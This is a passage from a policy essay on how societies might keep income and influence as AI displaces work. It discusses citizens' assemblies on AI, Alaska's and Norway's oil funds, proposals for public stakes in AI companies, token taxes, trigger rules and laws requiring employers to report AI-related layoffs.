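None of these sponsors made ownership of AI, or the political influence of people without jobs, the main question. The Swiss members came closest to these subjects on their own initiative. Besides writing about the tax, they used the phrase "AI, good servant, bad master" to say that they did not want AI making decisions in their place.

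Most national and international assemblies are still proposals. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and the committee's vice-chair, a member of a governing party, was still asking for one in June 2026. Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to include citizens in international talks. A report by the British group Connected by Data, which The Living Library summarises, proposes five ways to do this, including having citizens review the results of AI summits.

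### Why results go nowhere

The Swiss report calls the 20 proposals a "working basis" for politicians and academics, but no official has to answer them. Even a leader's promise may not be enough to get proposals adopted. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron told a French assembly of 150 citizens that he would pass on its climate proposals "without filter". He then rejected some and weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

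A legal duty on the government to reply to assemblies would help. The British government has two months to respond to a parliamentary committee's report, including the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. Parliament could give assemblies the same right to a response. Ministers could still say no, but they would have to give reasons that journalists and opponents could attack.

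Organisers sometimes measure whether participants felt heard, which is much easier to achieve than influence over policy. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens about AI, cites an experiment with software that links small discussion groups together. More than 80% of participants said they felt "more heard" than in an ordinary chat room. This result is useful for running good meetings, but the participants had no policy to influence.

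Sponsors also choose the question. The companies in the 2025 forum asked how people wanted AI agents to behave. They had less reason to ask whether employers should use agents to replace staff, or who should get the money if they did. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a good solution. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 residents, chosen by lottery, has picked the topics for the region's assemblies. Parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them.

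Even organisers who try to be neutral can shape the result through their choice of experts. The Swiss assembly heard its main lecture from a professor at EPFL's AI centre, and one of its proposals is lasting public funding for AI research at places such as EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently did not feel pushed, but they could not notice the absence of an argument they had never heard. Assemblies could reduce this problem by choosing some of the witnesses themselves, perhaps a translator who has lost most of her clients to AI and an economist who thinks the fear of job losses is overblown.

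Forty people are also too few to measure public opinion precisely. If the public is evenly split, a perfectly random group of 40 will quite often vote 24 to 16 one way or the other. There is a 45% chance that the group will include no one from a minority that makes up 2% of the population. Larger groups help, but an assembly's reasons are usually more useful than its vote count. A deliberative poll with several hundred people can then test how widely others share those reasons.

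Vague scenarios are another problem. If organisers ask what society should do when AI can perform all work, people have to guess about technology, prices and politics together, and they tend to repeat the guesses of the last expert they heard. People can more easily judge a concrete choice, such as one between two letters from the benefits office, where the first offers a monthly payment by right and the second offers a payment that is $200 higher but that an official can stop. An opinion article in the Miami Herald makes a similar case for testing Californians' views against hard choices, such as taxing the AI industry or protecting the state's lead in it.

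### Organising

An assembly can produce a well-argued opinion, but once it disbands its members cannot punish a government that ignores them. Emily Lin and Marshall Ganz recommend organising instead. Pascal, in *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection*, summarises this as people turning the resources they have into the power they need. Those resources might be union dues, spare evenings or a list of patients willing to talk to their MP. Progress organised in this way for embryo research in the years before the 1990 vote.

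In Colorado, organised groups took part directly in deciding how to replace the state's AI law. The law, passed in 2024, covers AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a flat. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that a deliberative poll in October 2025 asked 202 people from across the country and 52 Coloradans about the law's proposals. When Governor Jared Polis wanted a replacement, he called in business, education and consumer-rights advocates, who spent five months reaching an agreement, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

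Bell and Korinek recommend stronger unions and co-determination, especially in the office jobs that AI is likely to disrupt. Co-determination gives workers a legal say in how their employer uses technology. German works councils, which employees elect, already have some of this power. Since 2021 they have been able to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they need to assess an AI system. Because this right is continuing, workers do not have to wait to be invited to a consultation.

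Organised groups can also be biased, because they speak for their members. The people who packed the GM meetings were much more hostile to GM crops than the rest of the public. A union may defend its members' jobs at the expense of customers, or of young people who want to enter the trade. It also loses leverage as employers need its members less. An assembly can hear from people who belong to no organised group. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, concludes from three American cases that people are ready to take part when the process is well designed.

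The two approaches can work together. In Oregon, panels of about 20 voters chosen to reflect the state have studied ballot measures and written a page of findings for the official voters' guide. Campaigners decide what goes on the ballot and argue over it, and every voter can read what a panel of fellow voters concluded.

### A question for an assembly now

California could ask 100 residents, chosen by lottery, what a human official must do before a state agency uses AI to cut or stop somebody's benefits. The residents could answer without predicting when AI will be able to do every job. They could hear from people the agencies still employ who know the work, and from claimants who can describe what a wrongful cut did to them.

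The members would first need to know how often AI and officials make mistakes. Suppose an agency makes 200,000 decisions a year to cut or stop a payment, and the AI is wrong in 2% of them. An official's check costs $20 and catches half of the mistakes. If people can ask for a check, a quarter of those with a wrongful cut do so, along with 3% of everybody else. (All these figures are invented.)

| Rule | Cost of checks | Wrongful cuts caught | Wrongful cuts left |
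|---|---|---|---|
| An official checks every decision | $4 million | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| An official checks if the claimant objects | About $138,000 | 500 | 3,500 |
| No checks | $0 | 0 | 4,000 |

Checking every decision prevents 1,500 more wrongful cuts, at a cost of about $2,600 each. Experts can estimate that cost, but they have no special authority to say whether it is worth paying. Some members might also think a person about to lose her income should be able to speak to a human, even if the AI never made a mistake.

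They should also ask for a test of the officials. If the agency planted 100 errors and its officials caught only ten, checking every decision would cost $10,000 for each of the 400 wrongful cuts it prevented, and the members might prefer to spend the money on helping people object. They would also want to know who objects now, because people who are ill or who read English poorly may be the least likely to.

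Before the lottery, the legislature should commit to a reply. It could require the agency to publicly accept or reject each recommendation within 60 days, with reasons, and then hold its own recorded vote on a bill within six months. If legislators rejected a recommendation that two-thirds of the 100 participants had supported, they would have to put it on the ballot at the next state election. The participants could return a year later to see whether the agency was following the rule.

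A later legislature could still repeal all of this, so the assembly should hear from claimants' groups and the state employees' union at the start. Assembly members should bear in mind that the union has an interest in a rule that requires staff, but union members would also be the first to notice if an agency quietly stopped checking.

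## Income, ownership and rules fixed in advance

A later legislature can repeal almost any promise to people who have lost their jobs. Whether it does depends partly on what those people could do in response, and by then they may be able to do little. Economists call this a commitment problem. One side wants to make a promise and the other wants to accept it, but both can see that it won't be in the first side's interest to keep the promise when the time comes.

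### Why a promise can fail

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60 and the owners of companies get 40. The owners could bring in AI that would produce 200 next year without any workers. But they need the workers' cooperation, because only the workers can train the AI, and the workers could block the change by striking or voting against it. So the owners promise the workers 80 of next year's 200. That would leave 120 for the owners, and both groups would be better off.

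A year later the AI is running, and the most the former workers can do is hold protests that cost the owners 10. Breaking the promise would save the owners 80 and lose them only 10, so they offer the workers 10 and keep the rest. Workers who see this coming will refuse to help, and the two groups will stay at 60 and 40. The owners therefore also benefit from making the promise binding while the workers can still refuse.

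The owners' promise to pay the former workers is binding only if it would be expensive to break, because the owners will pay no more of what they owe than they would lose by refusing.

| What workers get in the first year | Cost to owners of going back on it | What workers receive in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| A promise of 80 | 10 | 10 |
| A law that courts enforce | 50 | 50 |
| 40% of company shares | 90 | 80 |

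Taking back shares costs the most here because it would alarm every other shareholder, and the owners are shareholders too.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine doubt that "any arrangement where you have no power" would stay stable in the long run. They accept that abundance could keep people comfortable, but warn that greed and rivalry between states have no natural stopping point. They note that tensions between countries have risen recently despite record wealth.

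The example also assumes that the owners decide alone. If former workers can still vote out a government that breaks the promise, the government may keep it. So the example does not prove that promises made late always fail, but it gives people a good reason to get promises in writing early.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who controls it | What it preserves | How it could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
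| Cash transfers | Taxpayers | The legislature, every year | Income | A budget vote or stricter eligibility rules |
| Individual capital accounts | Taxpayers, donors and families | The account holder, within limits | Income and a little influence | The holder sells, or the state taxes the account heavily |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or shareholders who have to give up shares | Managers whom politicians appoint | Income, and influence if the public directs the fund's votes | Politicians spend the capital or cut the dividend |
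| Tax on AI use | AI companies and their customers | The legislature and the tax authority | Public revenue | Repeal, evasion or foreign pressure |
| Trigger rule | Whoever the rule names | Legislators at first, then statisticians | Some of the influence people had when it passed | Repeal or manipulated figures |

### Cash

A government can start cash transfers within weeks, as the United States did in 2020. But giving each of about 342 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year, or 78% of federal revenue in fiscal 2025. Paying only people who have lost their jobs would cost much less, but officials would then decide who qualifies. Bell and Korinek warn against requiring recipients to work when there may be no work for them.

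Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes a June essay by Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that a large and permanent fall in demand for labour would probably require long-term income support for many workers. He suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

Cash payments protect people's living standards but leave them dependent on a yearly political decision. Alaska has made such payments for more than forty years, so its history is a test of how well they survive those decisions.

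### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund, whose capital the state may invest but not spend. The legislature then created a dividend by ordinary law, and in 1982 every resident, including children, received $1,000. Later payments varied with the fund's returns and reached $2,072 in 2015.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether Alaska's dividend discouraged people from working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before payments began in 1982. The proportion of Alaskans with a job was no lower than in this comparison group, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less, but that residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs for others.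 A dividend this small can't show whether people would keep working if they were given enough to live on, though that would matter less in a country where AI did most of the work.

The dividend's legal history is more relevant to the commitment problem. In 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected using fund earnings to pay for government, but the vote was only advisory. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and the state ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. It reasoned that the constitution protects the fund's capital but does not set aside its earnings for dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

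Alaskans then elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend and repay what they had lost. The legislature did not agree. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982 but worth less than a third as much. The old formula, which is still in the law, would have paid about $3,800.

The legislature did this because the dividend was competing directly with schools and the police for state money. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so falling oil revenue left less for all of them. A country that stopped taxing wages and lived on a fund could face the same conflict.

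Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and politicians have left the capital alone while repeatedly cutting the dividend. People who want a dividend to last should therefore put it in the constitution too, or make each person's share their own property. Guaranteeing a fixed amount would be risky, since the fund might have a bad decade. Guaranteeing residents a fixed fraction of whatever the fund pays out would be safer, because the state and its residents would gain and lose together. Still, Alaska has paid the dividend every year since 1982, through several recessions and changes of government, so even a weakly protected payment can last a long time if everybody gets it.

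Norwegian law sends the state's oil revenue to a fund, and parliament decides how much to take out for the ordinary budget. Citizens get no dividend and have no personal claim on the fund. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline to spend only the expected real return, which they estimated at 4% until 2017 and at 3% since then. They may spend more in a recession. The fund invests only abroad and generally may not own more than 10% of any company, so Norwegian politicians can't easily use it to run businesses.

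Successive Norwegian governments have largely kept to the spending guideline, even though no court would enforce it. One likely reason is that Norwegians still pay substantial taxes, so their government never had to choose between preserving the fund and paying for schools. If so, either a legal guarantee or a broad tax base can protect a fund, and Alaska's dividend had neither.

### What a tenth of corporate America would pay

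Shares in listed US companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the start of 2026. A public wealth fund that owned a tenth of them would hold $7 trillion, or about $20,500 for each resident. Each resident's yearly payment would depend on how much the fund could safely pay out.

| Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|
| 1.2%, roughly what companies pay in cash dividends | $246 |
| 3%, as in Norway | $614 |
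| 4% | $819 |
| 5% | $1,023 |

At 4%, a family of four would get about $3,300 a year. Wages and benefits currently come to about $50,000 a year per resident, so the fund would replace less than 2% of them. To pay everyone $2,000 a month, the fund would have to be about 29 times as large. That could happen only if AI made companies far more valuable, or if the fund owned much more than a tenth of them.

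A fund like this works best as insurance. If AI takes over most work and wages fall, profits and share prices should rise, and the dividend would rise with them. If AI falls short of expectations, the dividend stays small, but people still have their wages.

### Proposals for public stakes

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a fund of the same size that holds only stock in AI companies. His bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would take half the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales as a one-time tax. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. When Sanders published the bill in June 2026, Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

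The payment is uncertain. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, and he acknowledges that many AI firms are not yet profitable. A $7 trillion fund would need $350 billion in dividends every year to pay out 5%. The senator's office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses and the government will not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but residents who had come to rely on the payment would lose income if it fell.

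Sanders cares at least as much about influence as about income. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could, for example, block a decision that would cause widespread job losses. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would give voters a new, indirect say over AI, but a president who filled the commission with loyalists would control half the votes in every large AI company. Letting residents direct the votes attached to their own share of the fund would reduce that danger, though many would probably leave the choice to a default.

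President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. The ideas under discussion are government representatives on company boards, special taxes on the industry, and federal funding in exchange for shares, according to Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026). American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that his administration already owns shares in more than a dozen companies in other industries. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, and by July it had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

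In late August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had published no details of its plans as of July. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the Sanders bill in court as unconstitutional, according to the report. The British government has gone ahead with a £500 million fund that invests in AI start-ups, but the fund is meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay residents.

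A small public stake in an AI company would bring each citizen little money. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. That is about $175 per American, which would pay each person less than $9 a year at a 5% payout. Axios also points out that a government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to help it grow. The same government is supposed to regulate the company and perhaps slow it down. Norway avoids much of this conflict by spreading its fund over thousands of foreign companies.

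### Accounts that people own

A government can instead give people shares directly. The United States began doing so in 2026 with Trump Accounts, which hold investments for children. The government puts in $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and SpaceX and Elon Musk have promised two SpaceX shares for every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). The accounts held more than $9 billion at the start of December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That averages a little over $120 per child across all American children.

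The accounts will mostly help children whose families can add to them. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 will be worth about $2,400 when a child turns 18. Parents who also put in $5,000 a year, the most the law allows, would give their child more than $140,000. A payment that people have to claim will also tend to miss those who most need it. In late November, Michael Dell said that parents had not claimed over 90% of the 25 million accounts he had funded with $250 each (IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Michael Dell Urges US Parents to Claim $250 Trump Accounts* (2026)).

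Adults whose jobs AI might take get nothing from the scheme. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) proposes similar accounts for them that would hold technology shares.

Accounts are a good answer to the commitment problem, but people can lose their shares even if the government never touches them. Imas favors broad ownership of capital over a tax on AI companies, partly because he thinks a tax would discourage investment more, but he wants people to be unable to sell their stakes. Otherwise some would cash out because of an emergency, a bad decision or a scam, and end up with neither wages nor capital. He admits that this is paternalistic. It would also prevent people from using the money to start a business or pay for an operation. One compromise would be to let people sell part of their stake but require them to keep the rest for life.

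### Taxing AI where people use it

AI companies can easily avoid a tax on their profits if they can move the profits abroad. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) therefore proposes taxing the use of AI. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. Under a 10% token tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the customer's government, wherever the model ran. Greece or Argentina could therefore collect the tax without having an AI company of its own.

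The tax depends on an accurate count of tokens, and an AI company would have reason to report too few. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies, which run many of the models, to act as independent record keepers. They propose first trying to verify the count from outside. If that failed, the AI company would be charged a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, an idea from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, the law would make the company show auditors how its model had produced the text. They acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two methods work reliably, so for now the tax would depend on the third. Companies would resist it because it could reveal trade secrets.

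A firm could also avoid the tax by downloading a free model and running it on its own computers. To prevent this, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, or monitoring built into the chips themselves. Either would be an elaborate way to enforce a sales tax, and would give governments a new way to watch what people do with their computers.

The larger problem is that, to avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that businesses buy. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no tax on it, so the proposal, unlike the tax on automated tasks, would not discourage layoffs. It might not raise much either. If American households spent $50 billion a year on AI services (an invented figure), a 10% tax would bring in $5 billion, or about $15 per person. Taxing business use would raise more and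 reach the firms that automate, but it would also make useful AI more expensive for hospitals and small companies.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing power. If a company finds a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing power, a tax on computing power would raise half as much, although the AI still replaces the same amount of human work. But the tax in their example is 10% of the price, so it would also raise half as much if competition halved the price of a token. Only a fixed charge per token would avoid this.

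They want governments to pass the tax before losing the incentive to look after their citizens, but to phase it in only once AI profits are enormous, so as to protect innovation. A government could do both by passing the law now and writing into it the conditions under which the tax begins.

### A rule that acts by itself

A trigger rule is a law that takes effect when a stated indicator crosses a stated level. The United States already has several. Since 1975, Social Security payments have risen automatically with prices, and politicians have mostly left this alone because tens of millions of people gain from it. By contrast, Medicare had a formula that would have cut its payments to doctors, and Congress overrode it 17 times before repealing it in 2015. Another Medicare rule requires the president to propose a law when the programme draws too heavily on general taxes, but presidents have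 mostly ignored it. A trigger rule seems more likely to survive if it pays money to a large group and takes effect without further action by politicians.

The choice of baseline also matters. States extend unemployment benefits when unemployment is high and well above its level in previous years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as a rise, and many states had to stop the extra payments while jobs were still scarce. A slow loss of wages could similarly fail to trigger a rule with a moving baseline, so the sample rule below uses a fixed one.

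| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Employees' pay and benefits as a share of US domestic income, leaving out sales taxes and tariffs |
| Level | 3 percentage points below the average for 2026 |
| Delay | Four quarters in a row |
| Action | Each year, every company with over $1 billion in US sales gives a public fund new shares equal to 0.5% of its stock, or the same value in cash. The fund pays its income equally to all residents. |
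| End | The share of income recovers to within 1 point of the 2026 average for four quarters, or the fund owns 10% of the companies |
| Safeguard | The law fixes the formula. If statisticians change their methods, they also have to publish the old series for ten years, and an outside auditor recalculates both. |

Leaving out tariffs prevents a change in trade policy from triggering the rule. The 3-point margin is several times larger than the revision statisticians made to the labour share in November 2026, so an ordinary correction would not trigger it either. Existing shareholders would pay by losing about 0.5% of the value of their holdings each year. The fund would take about 21 years to reach 10%.

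The safeguard is necessary because governments do change inconvenient statistics. Argentina had issued securities that paid investors extra when the economy grew fast enough. In 2014 it changed how it calculated GDP, and growth for 2013 came out just below the level that required a payment. A London court ruled in 2023 that Argentina owed the investors about €1.3 billion. These investors had a contract, lawyers and a foreign court, but people waiting for a dividend might have none of these, so the law should let any resident sue.

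The rule would respond too slowly to a gradual decline in workers' share of income. Payments into the fund would start after about two and a half years if the share fell by 2 percentage points a year, but only after about ten years if it fell by a third of a point a year. By then, people might have much less power to defend the payments. A government worried about this could begin small yearly contributions now and increase them when the trigger is met.

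Congress could also repeal the rule by an ordinary vote, since one Congress cannot bind the next. Taking back shares that the fund already held in residents' names would be harder, which is a good reason for the action to transfer ownership and not just start another benefit.

### Counting the jobs that AI replaces

It would be simpler to start payments when AI causes a certain number of layoffs, but this requires employers to report those layoffs honestly. Since 2025, New York has asked employers whether AI is a cause of large layoffs, in the notices they must file beforehand. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. It also reports a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total.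 The two counts cover different places and different kinds of announcement. Employers may also be more willing to cite AI to investors, who like efficiency, than to a labour department.

A California law, SB 951, requires much more detail. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies to workplaces with at least 75 employees that lay off 50 or more within 30 days, close, or move far away. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the employer must report the number, occupation and location of the jobs affected, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. The state will publish a quarterly summary.

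An earlier draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would also have required employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators replaced this requirement with a single study, due by January 2028. The dropped requirement was probably the most useful part of the draft for early warning. The law also does not cover a company that lays off 40 people in January and 40 in March.

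Connecticut has also had a reporting duty since October 2026. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under their bill, both companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department when they lay people off because of AI. A version reached the House in June 2026, but neither chamber has passed it. Giella quotes employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb as saying that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

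These laws cost little and are worth having, since they can show which occupations are losing work. But if ticking a box can trigger a new tax, an employer has a reason not to tick it. National income figures are a safer trigger because no single company can change them much.

### Flight, innovation and wrong forecasts

Companies might leave a country that takes part of their stock or taxes them more. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that taxes influence where inventive people and firms settle. A tax on use is harder to escape by moving, because a company that relocates its headquarters still owes the tax on sales to local customers. The Sanders bill includes rules against moving offshore, but they can't stop people from starting the next AI company somewhere else.

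Taking shares from companies could also discourage investment, even if the government promises to do it only once. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and investors expect it to bring in $12 billion. If they see a one-in-five chance that the state will take half of that, they expect $10.8 billion on average and still build. If they see a two-in-five chance, they expect $9.6 billion and don't. The government therefore has its own commitment problem, because investors have to believe that it won't take more later. A small, predictable contribution under a rule fixed in advance should discourage investment less than a sudden demand for half. Buying shares at the market price would discourage it even less, but taxpayers would have to pay for them.

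People may also end up depending on the state. This criticism applies most to cash transfers, because they move the burden of providing people's income from many employers to one government budget. Personal accounts avoid more of this dependence than the other options, though their owners still rely on the courts.

The forecast could be wrong. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread AI disruption to the labour market as of July 2026, and it warns that earlier investment booms in canals, railways and the internet often ended in crashes. A fund that bought only AI shares at the top of a boom could lose most of its value. A fund that owned a tenth of everything would be safer, though eight technology companies now make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the fund held shares in about the same proportions as the index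 and those eight companies halved in value, the $819 payment would fall to roughly $650.

If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, broad share ownership and better statistics would still be worth having, and a trigger rule whose conditions were never met would do little harm. A heavy tax on AI, however, would mostly slow down a technology that was helping people at work.

Countries without AI companies have the fewest options. They can tax their own residents' use of AI, but the United States may retaliate. In 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did with its data protection law despite American opposition. A country could also buy foreign shares, as Norway does, but one where average income is $2,000 a year could not match the $20,500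 per person in the American example. Its people would have to rely on richer countries to share, and they could not use a vote to hold those governments to a promise, as Americans could with their own.
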